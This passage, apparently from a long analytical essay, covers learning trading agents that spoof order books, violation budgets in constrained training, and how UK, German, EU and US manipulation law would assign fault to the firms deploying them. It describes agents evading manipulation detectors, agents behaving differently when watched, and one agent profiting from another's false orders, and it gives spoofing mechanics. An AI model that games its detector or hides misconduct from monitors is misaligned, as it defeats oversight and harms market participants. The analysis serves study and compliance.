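The book counts as buy-heavy when $\omega$ is above one third and sell-heavy when it is below minus one third. A spoof works by pushing the book from one condition to the other. In Nasdaq data for Apple shares from April 2023, an order to sell at the best ask had a 19.1% chance of filling within a second when the book was buy-heavy and a 10.5% chance when it was sell-heavy.

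*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) gives the main conditions under which an algorithm can learn to manipulate the order book. A sell order must be more likely to fill than a buy order when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when it is sell-heavy. Large orders must also be able to tilt the book. When these conditions hold, the algorithm learns to manipulate the book under some settings. Apple, Amazon and Intel shares all met the conditions.

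The key setting is the market maker's aversion to holding inventory. The objective subtracts a penalty, $\alpha$ times the square of the holdings, from each period's gain. A lower $\alpha$ makes spoofing more frequent, because the market maker is penalized less for the resulting inventory if someone trades against the false order. A firm could therefore increase its agent's spoofing by relaxing a risk limit, without changing the violation budget or the detector. Spoofing stops being worthwhile as the gap between the best bid and ask shrinks to zero.

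The finding that the algorithm sometimes does better if its large order fills would complicate the design of a cost signal. When the order fills, the algorithm can close the position quickly at a profit. A detector that looks for cancelled orders would miss this strategy, which also fits the American definition of spoofing poorly because that definition requires an intent to cancel.

When algorithms learn side by side, one can also do most of the manipulating while another profits from its false orders. In one simulation based on Amazon shares, two market makers started with the same inventory and made a decision every half second. Over 50 decisions, one averaged 15.2 manipulative sequences and the other 1.2. A detector that scored each market maker separately would find little manipulation by the second.

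None of these studies trained a trading agent in a CMDP with a manipulation cost and an explicit budget. Byrd scaled rewards and action values, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues imposed a fixed fine, and Cartea and colleagues did not penalize manipulation because they wanted to see whether it would appear. The mathematics therefore gives us only a prediction that a budgeted agent would drift towards whatever its detector misses, though Byrd's results support it indirectly.

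### Complying with the rules or avoiding detection

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised the same worry in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He imagined a trading agent called Flo that profits by predicting what other traders will do. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the best profits and start to make shocks worse. Hall suggested training such agents on the regulatory rule book, and reinforcing the rules regularly so that later training does not erase them. He added that firms would need to test that an agent values compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught".

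Hall also pointed out that an agent will target whatever measure its designers put in the reward. If the measure is a stand-in for something else, as a manipulation detector is, the two may match at first and diverge later.

Hall put the worry more directly in a later webinar, describing the fear that an agent "just trains itself to not get caught breaking the rules" (Academy of Social Sciences, *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*). Hall's most recent speech on the subject, *Principals and Agents*, dates from 11 November (Bank of England, 2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned of collusion, greater volatility and threats to liquidity supply.

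In the webinar, Hall called finance a good place to test whether AI can follow rules, because the regulations are already written down "pretty clearly". Byrd's premise is nearly the opposite, that there are examples of spoofing but no definition a programmer could write. Both have a point, since the prohibition is short and public but applying it takes judgement. An agent trained on a detector learns from the detector's approximation of that judgement.

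Hall's phrase could describe two different problems, and the simpler one doesn't require the agent to intend to evade detection. Byrd's agent received only a few facts about its holdings, its open orders and the price, and it had no representation of a regulator or of being caught. Training against a detector discourages only what the detector flags, so the result can still look like evasion. Action reranking does even less to discourage spoofing, because it changes which action the agent picks without lowering the profit credited to a spoof. An agent trained that way might well start spoofing if the firm switched the detector off.

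The harder problem would arise with agents that can tell when someone is monitoring them. In June, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, according to a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). A firm that measured such an agent's violations only in supervised tests would underestimate how often it manipulates the live market. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that outsiders may be unable to verify an AI agent's objectives at all, which would make misalignment undetectable.

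The ban on manipulation applies to conduct, so a firm can make progress without settling what its agent values. Byrd recommends using several detectors together. If the firm kept one of them out of training, that detector would give a more independent score, at least until the firm started using it to choose between agents.

People could also review a random sample of the windows that the detector did not flag. Suppose an agent has 1,000 windows a day. By the same arithmetic as for clean test days, reviewers would have to check 60,000 windows, or 1.2 million orders and cancellations, and find no violations to show with 95% confidence that the agent averages less than 0.05 missed violations a day. They would also have to recognise manipulation, including kinds that no human trader has tried.

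## What a chosen budget shows about the firm's state of mind

Even a perfect detector would show only what an agent did, but several rules against manipulation also require proof of what somebody intended, knew or ignored. Legislators wrote those rules for people, so an investigator would turn to the staff who trained and deployed the agent. The violation budget they chose might be one of the few written records of what they expected the agent to do.

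### Degrees of fault

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, gives widely used definitions of mental states. A person acts with purpose if they consciously aim to cause the result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain that it will follow, whether or not they want it. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence means failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have noticed it. Some rules impose liability without fault, so the act alone is enough.

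The size of a budget matters more for knowledge and recklessness than for purpose, because only the first two depend on how likely the result is. Someone who tries to kill a person by shooting from a mile away acts with the purpose of killing, even though the shot will probably miss.

The table compares four firms that each train and deploy the example agent. The third firm trained its agent never to spoof, but training only approximates the best policy. The firm found in testing that the agent still spoofed once on 2% of days, and deployed it anyway.

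| Firm | Spoofs per year | Chance of at least one spoof in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.05 a day | 12.5 | 99.9997% |
| Chance constraint with $\delta$ of one in a million | 0.0025 | 0.025% |
| Budget of zero, known residual rate of 0.02 a day | 5 | 99.4% |
| No manipulation constraint | 2,500 | 100% |

The figures assume that days are independent and that the first firm's agent spoofs at most once a day. A violation is nearly as certain at the firm with a zero budget as at the firm with a budget of 0.05, although only the latter meant to allow any.

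### Civil liability in Britain

Article 15 of MAR comes closest to liability without fault. *MAR 1 Market Abuse*, guidance on the regulation from the British regulator FCA, states that a person can breach the article without intending to commit market abuse. The Upper Tribunal took the same position in its 2025 decision on the three traders in Italian bond futures. Which signal an order gave is an objective question, and the FCA does not have to prove that the trader wanted to manipulate the market. *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations* (Leonard, Haas and Pegden, 2024) points out that the authorities do not have to show that prices moved either.

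Intention still matters, because a tribunal has to decide whether the signal was false. The Upper Tribunal relied on a 2020 High Court judgment, *Burford Capital v London Stock Exchange*, which gives the example of two sellers who each offer shares at £10 and then withdraw the offer. One wanted to sell at £10, found no buyer and refused to go lower. The other never meant to sell and only wanted to move the price. They look identical from the outside, but only the second sent a false signal. Not realising that the signal was false would be no defence for that seller.

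This reasoning also protects traders who place every order intending to trade. Cancelling and replacing those orders does not send a false signal, even when the pattern looks like spoofing, so honest trading is less likely to breach MAR than the wording of Article 12 alone suggests.

When a trained agent places an order, it is unclear whose intention counts, because nobody at the firm has a view about that particular order. A tribunal could instead ask what the agent would have done with it. To find out, the firm can restart a simulation thousands of times from the moment the agent placed the order and count how often the agent lets the order trade. If the agent's small bids often trade but its offers of 20,000 shares almost never do, because it cancels them whenever a buyer comes close, the large offers were not placed in order to trade.

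Such a test would be more direct than anything available for a human trader. In the 2025 case, the FCA had to infer the traders' intentions mainly from their trading. It alleged that only 1.5% of their large orders were even partly filled, compared with 72.28% for other participants. It also alleged that they placed just 1.93% of those orders at the best available price, while other participants placed 80.34% of theirs at that price or better.

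If a tribunal accepted the policy's behaviour as a substitute for intention, all four firms would breach MAR as soon as one spoof reached the market. That substitution is an inference, since neither the *Burford* case nor the 2025 decision concerned a learning agent. The rule that the FCA need not prove an intent to manipulate is settled.

The budget matters more for the individuals who approved it. The FCA fined the three traders and also banned them from the industry for dishonesty. The test for dishonesty is whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest, given what the person actually knew or believed, even if that person disagrees. A manager who approved a budget of 0.05 knowing that it meant about 12 spoofs a year could not answer a charge of dishonesty by saying that positive budgets are normal in machine learning.

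The 2025 decision did not settle whether the Tribunal could penalise the traders for recklessness that the FCA had never formally alleged. The FCA had alleged deliberate and dishonest conduct, and suggested only shortly before the hearing that the Tribunal might need to consider recklessness. The traders objected, and the Tribunal did not decide the point because it found that they had acted deliberately. The question could become the main issue for a firm whose agent did the trading.

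### Recklessness in Germany and intent in EU criminal law

Germany applies the EU version of MAR but links its sanctions to fault. According to BaFin's *Market manipulation as an administrative offence*, manipulation is an administrative offence if the responsible person acted recklessly, meaning they were extremely careless and ignored what they should have known given their skills and knowledge. Besides MAR's general maximum fines, BaFin can impose a fine of up to three times the benefit gained.

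This definition is broader than the Model Penal Code's because it covers people who never noticed the risk but should have. It is a good fit for the firm that set no constraint, since a firm able to build a reinforcement learning agent has the skills to know that training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. It also fits the firm that deployed its agent after seeing it spoof in tests.

The firm with a $\delta$ of one in a million has a stronger defense. On average, its agent would spoof on one day in 4,000 years of trading and earn five cents a year from it. If the one-in-a-million figure is right, accepting that risk is hardly extreme carelessness. But confirming the figure would take about three million simulated days without spoofing, and the firm could still be careless if it relied on that result without checking how well the simulator matched the real market.

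BaFin also describes an intermediate case, in which someone intentionally commits a manipulative act without intending to influence the exchange price, which can still be an administrative offence. A firm that accepted some spoofing in its budget but did not consider the effect on prices might fall into this category.

Criminal law requires a more culpable state of mind. Directive 2014/57/EU, on criminal sanctions for market abuse, obliges EU member states to criminalise manipulation at least when it is serious and intentional. They may also criminalise reckless manipulation. The United Kingdom did not take part in the directive and has its own criminal offences.

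Whether a budget of 0.05 shows intent depends on national law. Under German criminal law, a person acts intentionally if they foresee a result as possible and accept it, which is known as conditional intent. A positive budget looks very much like written acceptance of some violations. A firm with a zero budget could reply that it had hoped for none, but this would be less persuasive if it had seen the test results. If a firm set no constraint and nothing shows that anyone considered the risk, a prosecutor would have little evidence of intent.

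### *United States v. Coscia*

To prove spoofing under American law, a prosecutor must show that the trader placed an order intending to cancel it. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness is not enough. The leading case on proving this intent in automated trading is *United States v. Coscia*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 2017.

Michael Coscia traded futures for about ten weeks in 2011 using two programs that the designer Jeremiah Park had built for him. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the court's opinion, describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia's program placed a small sell order above the market price, then large buy orders at rising prices just below the sell order. Once the small order had sold, the program reversed the process to buy the contracts back at a lower price. The round took about two-thirds of a second. In total, the programs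 placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million. A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

The court found Coscia's intent in the design of his programs, which cancelled those orders without his deciding on each one. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled large orders when those orders began to fill, once the small orders had filled, or after a short time, usually measured in milliseconds. They did not protect the small orders in the same way. When the CFTC asked Coscia why, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

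The trading records supported this evidence. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of the small orders filled but only 0.08% of the large ones did. 0.57% of the large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. The court said that no single piece of evidence necessarily proves spoofing, but a jury could easily infer intent from all of it together.

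Coscia argued that many lawful orders come with instructions to cancel. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is cancelled unless it can be filled completely at once. Judge Ripple replied that traders design such orders to be filled if certain events occur, whereas Coscia meant to cancel his large orders in every case.

This distinction is hard to apply to a trained agent, because training, not a person, produces its cancellation rules. The simulation test described above could show that the agent practically always cancels its large offers, but a prosecutor would still have to connect that behaviour to a person's intent. Coscia had asked for a decoy, while a firm with a budget of 0.05 gave its training algorithm a reward that counted profits from spoofing, a detector that recognised spoofing and a limit on how much spoofing was acceptable.

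The defence would say that the firm asked for less spoofing, since its agent would have spoofed 2,500 times a year without the limit. The prosecution would say that the firm could have eliminated spoofing by giving up 1 a day in profit, and that its training logs showed a multiplier of 20, equal to the profit from one spoof. Both descriptions are accurate. The outcome might depend on whether anyone at the firm understood what the multiplier meant, which internal messages could show.

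Such a defence is a claim of good faith, which a later decision makes riskier in fraud cases. In August 2025, the same appeals court decided *United States v. Smith*, which concerned three former JPMorgan commodities traders. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, the court rejected their argument that spoof orders are not fraudulent because they do not misrepresent an essential part of the bargain. The court also made it effectively impossible to challenge on appeal a trial judge's refusal to instruct the jury on good faith.

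### American rules on recklessness and purpose

Other American provisions require different states of mind. The CFTC's Rule 180.1, which implements section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act, covers anyone who intentionally or recklessly uses a manipulative or deceptive device. For this rule, the CFTC defines recklessness as departing so far from ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. This definition is narrower than BaFin's because extreme carelessness counts mainly as a sign that the person was aware.

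A firm that deploys an agent after watching it spoof in tests would have trouble meeting even this standard of care. A positive budget chosen for profit would be at least as hard to defend. Whether the firm with no constraint met the standard would depend on how obvious the danger was when it deployed the agent.

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which applies to shares, requires the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. A spoof makes money only by inducing others to trade, so the agent's behaviour matches the provision closely. But the statute requires a person to have that purpose, and the firm's staff may have consciously aimed only for profit, without much interest in how the agent made it. A prosecutor could argue that someone who adopts a goal also adopts the means they know will serve it. That argument is easier to make against a firm that had identified spoofing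 as a violation and set a budget for it.

A court also needs a way to attribute a state of mind to a firm, as distinct from its staff. The Commodity Exchange Act treats the acts of any official, agent or other person acting for a firm, within the scope of their employment or office, as the firm's own. This wording does not obviously cover software, so a prosecutor would probably rely on the acts of the firm's engineers and managers.

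### Knowing that some order will be unlawful

Even staff who fully understood a budget of 0.05 would know only that some of the agent's orders would almost certainly be spoofs, not which ones. Kenneth Simons, an American legal scholar, discusses this kind of awareness in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A company that builds skyscrapers may be practically certain that some worker will die on one of its sites. A driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and does not brake may be no more certain of causing a death, but most people would judge the driver far more harshly.

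Simons argues that the law is broadly right to distinguish the two, and that adding up small risks over many acts should not by itself make the harm knowing. Otherwise a large builder would count as a knowing killer, while a small builder who took the same care on each site would not. American tort law draws a similar line. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary, would limit this kind of knowledge to near-certain harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one area.

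The argument helps the firm with a $\delta$ of one in a million. With one agent, the firm has no reason to expect a spoof within a human lifetime. With 12,000 agents, it could be about 95% sure of at least one spoofing day each year. It would still know nothing more about any individual order, and it would be odd if adding equally safe agents made it a knowing spoofer.

The comparison with deaths on a building site helps the firm with a budget of 0.05 much less than the firm with a zero budget. Those deaths contribute nothing to the building, and the builder would gladly avoid them at no cost, but spoofs produce all the extra profit that the budget allows. The philosopher Antony Duff has proposed testing for intention by asking whether a person's action would have failed if the result had not happened. If the agent never spoofed, the firm with a zero budget would have succeeded, while the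 firm with a budget of 0.05 would earn 10 a day instead of 11. Whether that counts as failure depends on why the firm chose a positive budget, which its reaction would help to show. A firm that cut the budget to zero after noticing that its agent left it unused was treating the budget as a tolerance, unlike a firm that adjusted the training until the agent used it.

Not knowing which order will be the spoof is also a weak excuse for a person who has arranged for chance to choose it. A desk head who tells a trader to spoof on one randomly chosen day a month plainly intends some orders to be unlawful. The budget firm's best reply is that it never told its agent to spoof; it only set a limit on violations, and the agent learned to spoof in training. Only staff who did not know that the best policy uses the whole budget can give that reply.

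In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan reject the premise that knowledge is a separate grade of fault. They argue that blame depends on the risks a person believes they are imposing and on their reasons for doing so. On this view, it would not matter whether the chance of a spoof was 95% or 99.9997%, or whether anyone could identify the order. The builder has a good reason for imposing a small risk on each worker, whereas the firm chose 0.05 over zero for a profit of 1 a day, taken from the people its agent deceives. The statutes define the offences differently, but a jury may react in much this way.

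### The four firms compared

The table shows how each rule would probably apply to a firm, or its responsible staff, once a spoof reached the market.

| Rule and required state of mind | Budget of 0.05 | $\delta$ of one in a million | Zero budget, known residual rate | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAR in the UK: no intent to manipulate needed | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| German administrative offence: recklessness | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
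| EU criminal directive: intent, serious cases | Arguable | Unlikely | Arguable, but weaker | Unlikely |
| US spoofing provision: intent to cancel | Arguable | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| CFTC Rule 180.1: recklessness | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Arguable |
| Section 9(a)(2), shares only: purpose of inducing trades | Arguable | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The states of mind in the left-hand column come from statutes, rules, official guidance and court decisions, and are largely settled. The other columns are inference. *Coscia* involved a program that followed written rules, and the 2025 British case involved human traders.

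Ranking the firms by fault gives a very different order from ranking them by conduct. The firm with no constraint spoofs 200 times as often as the firm with a budget of 0.05, but it is less exposed to liability under every rule that requires intent or purpose.

### Agents that nobody designed to manipulate

That advantage depends on ignorance, which research is making harder to claim. In a 2021 draft, Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman trained an agent to seek profit in a simulated market that included a benchmark (a published reference price). The agent learned to trade in ways that plausibly amounted to manipulating the benchmark, though nobody had designed it to. In the simulations by Byrd and by Cartea and colleagues, agents likewise learned to spoof from ordinary trading actions.

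More recently, *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, described simulations in which reinforcement learning traders colluded and even manipulated prices for profit. In a February 2025 speech quoted by Fishman (2025), Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, similarly warned that AI agents directed to maximise profits might converge on coordinated market manipulation.

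All of this evidence comes from simulations or hypothetical scenarios, so a firm cannot use it to estimate how likely its own agent is to manipulate a real market, but it does show what to test for. After these publications, a firm that gave an agent a profit target and the ability to cancel orders, and never checked for spoofing, would have trouble persuading BaFin that it could not have known the agent might spoof.

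American law can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that this requires a person to have believed a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A firm might therefore be treated as knowing that its agent was spoofing if an engineer had warned that it probably was and a manager had cancelled the test that would have confirmed it. The rule would not apply to a firm where the question never came up.

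### Whether writing a manipulation cost creates evidence

A firm that writes a manipulation cost into its training code creates a record that it foresaw manipulation. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the firm to avoid that record by leaving the cost out, which would be bad for the market.

The record would certainly matter as evidence. Leonard and colleagues list an algorithm's code among the contemporaneous evidence of a trader's purpose, citing *Coscia* as an example. They add that investigators increasingly rely on trading data because they often lack revealing messages. The budget is therefore most damaging to the firm when the trading data are weakest as evidence. The FCA's case against the three bond traders listed 233 occasions in two months. Over the same period, the agent with no constraint would spoof more than 400 times, and the pattern alone might prove what it was doing.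 The agent with a budget of 0.05 would spoof about twice. Two cancelled orders prove almost nothing by themselves, since traders cancel most of their orders, but they are much stronger evidence when combined with a file that permits them.

A written plan can by itself be the basis of a case. *Rangecourt SA, Edmund Lloyd Rowland, Vladimir Bolelyy v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), an Upper Tribunal case, concerned a private bank, formerly Banque Havilland, where staff had prepared a document describing a market manipulation strategy. The issues included whether they had lacked integrity in preparing it and whether their conduct counted as the bank's. The plan was aimed at the Qatari economy, and the Tribunal set fines of £4 million for the bank, £352,000 for Rowland and £14,200 for Bolelyy, according to Financial Reporter's *Tribunal upholds FCA decision to fine bank and two employees*.

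A training script with a budget of 0.05 is much more ambiguous than a plan to damage a country's economy. Even so, the case should worry a firm that assumes an internal file cannot get it into legal trouble before any order reaches the market.

Not measuring manipulation gives a firm no protection from civil liability under MAR, and little from rules based on recklessness. It would also leave the firm without evidence to show a regulator who asked why its agent had placed a suspicious order. The traders in the 2025 case had a similar problem. They said that their large orders belonged to legitimate strategies for hedging and gathering information. Linklaters notes that the Tribunal did not regard such strategies as improper in principle, but that it looked for records of approval by managers or compliance staff, and of plans and results, and found none. A firm that never measured manipulation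 would also have to explain how it had met its duties to test and monitor its algorithms.

The contents of a firm's records matter more than the fact that it kept them. Records of a cost signal with a budget of zero, test results, a decision to withhold the agent until the spoofing stopped, and who made that decision would all help to show that the firm was trying to comply. The same cost signal with a budget of 0.05, and a memo about the profit lost at lower settings, would suggest that the firm accepted some spoofing for the sake of profit. The firm that set a zero budget but knew its trained agent still sometimes spoofed falls between these two cases. Its training records help it, but its test report, combined with its decision to deploy the agent, may be the best evidence against it.

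The lawyer's advice still has some merit under the American spoofing provision, though. Because that provision requires intent, a firm that never wrote down the word "spoofing" would be harder to convict than one that tried to reduce spoofing but allowed a little. The safest course under every rule is to write the cost, set the budget to zero and not deploy an agent that still spoofs, but a firm that wanted the extra profit would have a reason to avoid mentioning spoofing in writing.

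### Proposals for reform

Several scholars think that rules based on human intent do not suit autonomous traders. Goldstein, for example, argues that authorities usually detect collusion through explicit communication or shared intent, but that AI systems may reach the same outcome in another way.

Azzutti's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (University of Hamburg, 2024), offers a fuller programme for the EU. It distinguishes four situations: AI as the victim of manipulation, unintended consequences of the traditional kind, conscious misuse by people, and autonomous misconduct by the AI. Manipulation by an agent that the firm left unconstrained is the clearest example of the last. A positive budget is harder to classify, because people chose to permit the misconduct and the agent learned how to commit it.

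Azzutti recommends a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation, which would put less weight on state of mind. The change might be modest for civil cases under MAR, where authorities already don't have to prove intent to manipulate. It would matter far more in criminal law. If American legislators adopted a similar definition, the firm with no constraint would lose its advantage.

*Burford* suggests the main objection to defining manipulation by harm alone. The two sellers at £10 place and withdraw identical offers, and other traders may lose the same amount by reacting to either of them, so the definition would have to treat both sellers as guilty or both as innocent. Large honest orders also move prices, and the definition would need another way to protect them. It might also miss a spoof that fooled nobody, which MAR now covers. Asking what the agent's policy would have done if a buyer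 had come close would still distinguish the sellers, without requiring proof of anyone's thoughts.

Azzutti also proposes a liability framework with separate criminal and administrative layers. This would allow a lower standard of fault for fines than for prison, as German law already does. However, fines without proof of fault could discourage firms from using learning agents even for honest trading. That concern is greater for a firm that tested thoroughly and met an unforeseeable failure than for any of the three firms that expected spoofing or never looked for it.

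The dissertation's last proposal is the most relevant to firms that leave manipulation out of the training problem. Azzutti would depart from the principle that financial rules should treat all technologies alike, and would impose requirements on AI trading systems throughout their life, in proportion to their risk, as the EU's AI Act does for AI systems. If firms also had to record what they trained an agent to avoid and how often it still did it, they could no longer improve their legal position by omitting manipulation.

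Recent legal changes have not gone that far. The British guidance that MAR does not require intent dates from 2016, and the FCA kept that guidance when it last updated the chapter in October 2025. *Smith* strengthened the case for prosecuting spoofing as fraud, but fraud still requires intent. The European Commission's 2026 amendment deals with the indicators of manipulation and does not change the required state of mind.
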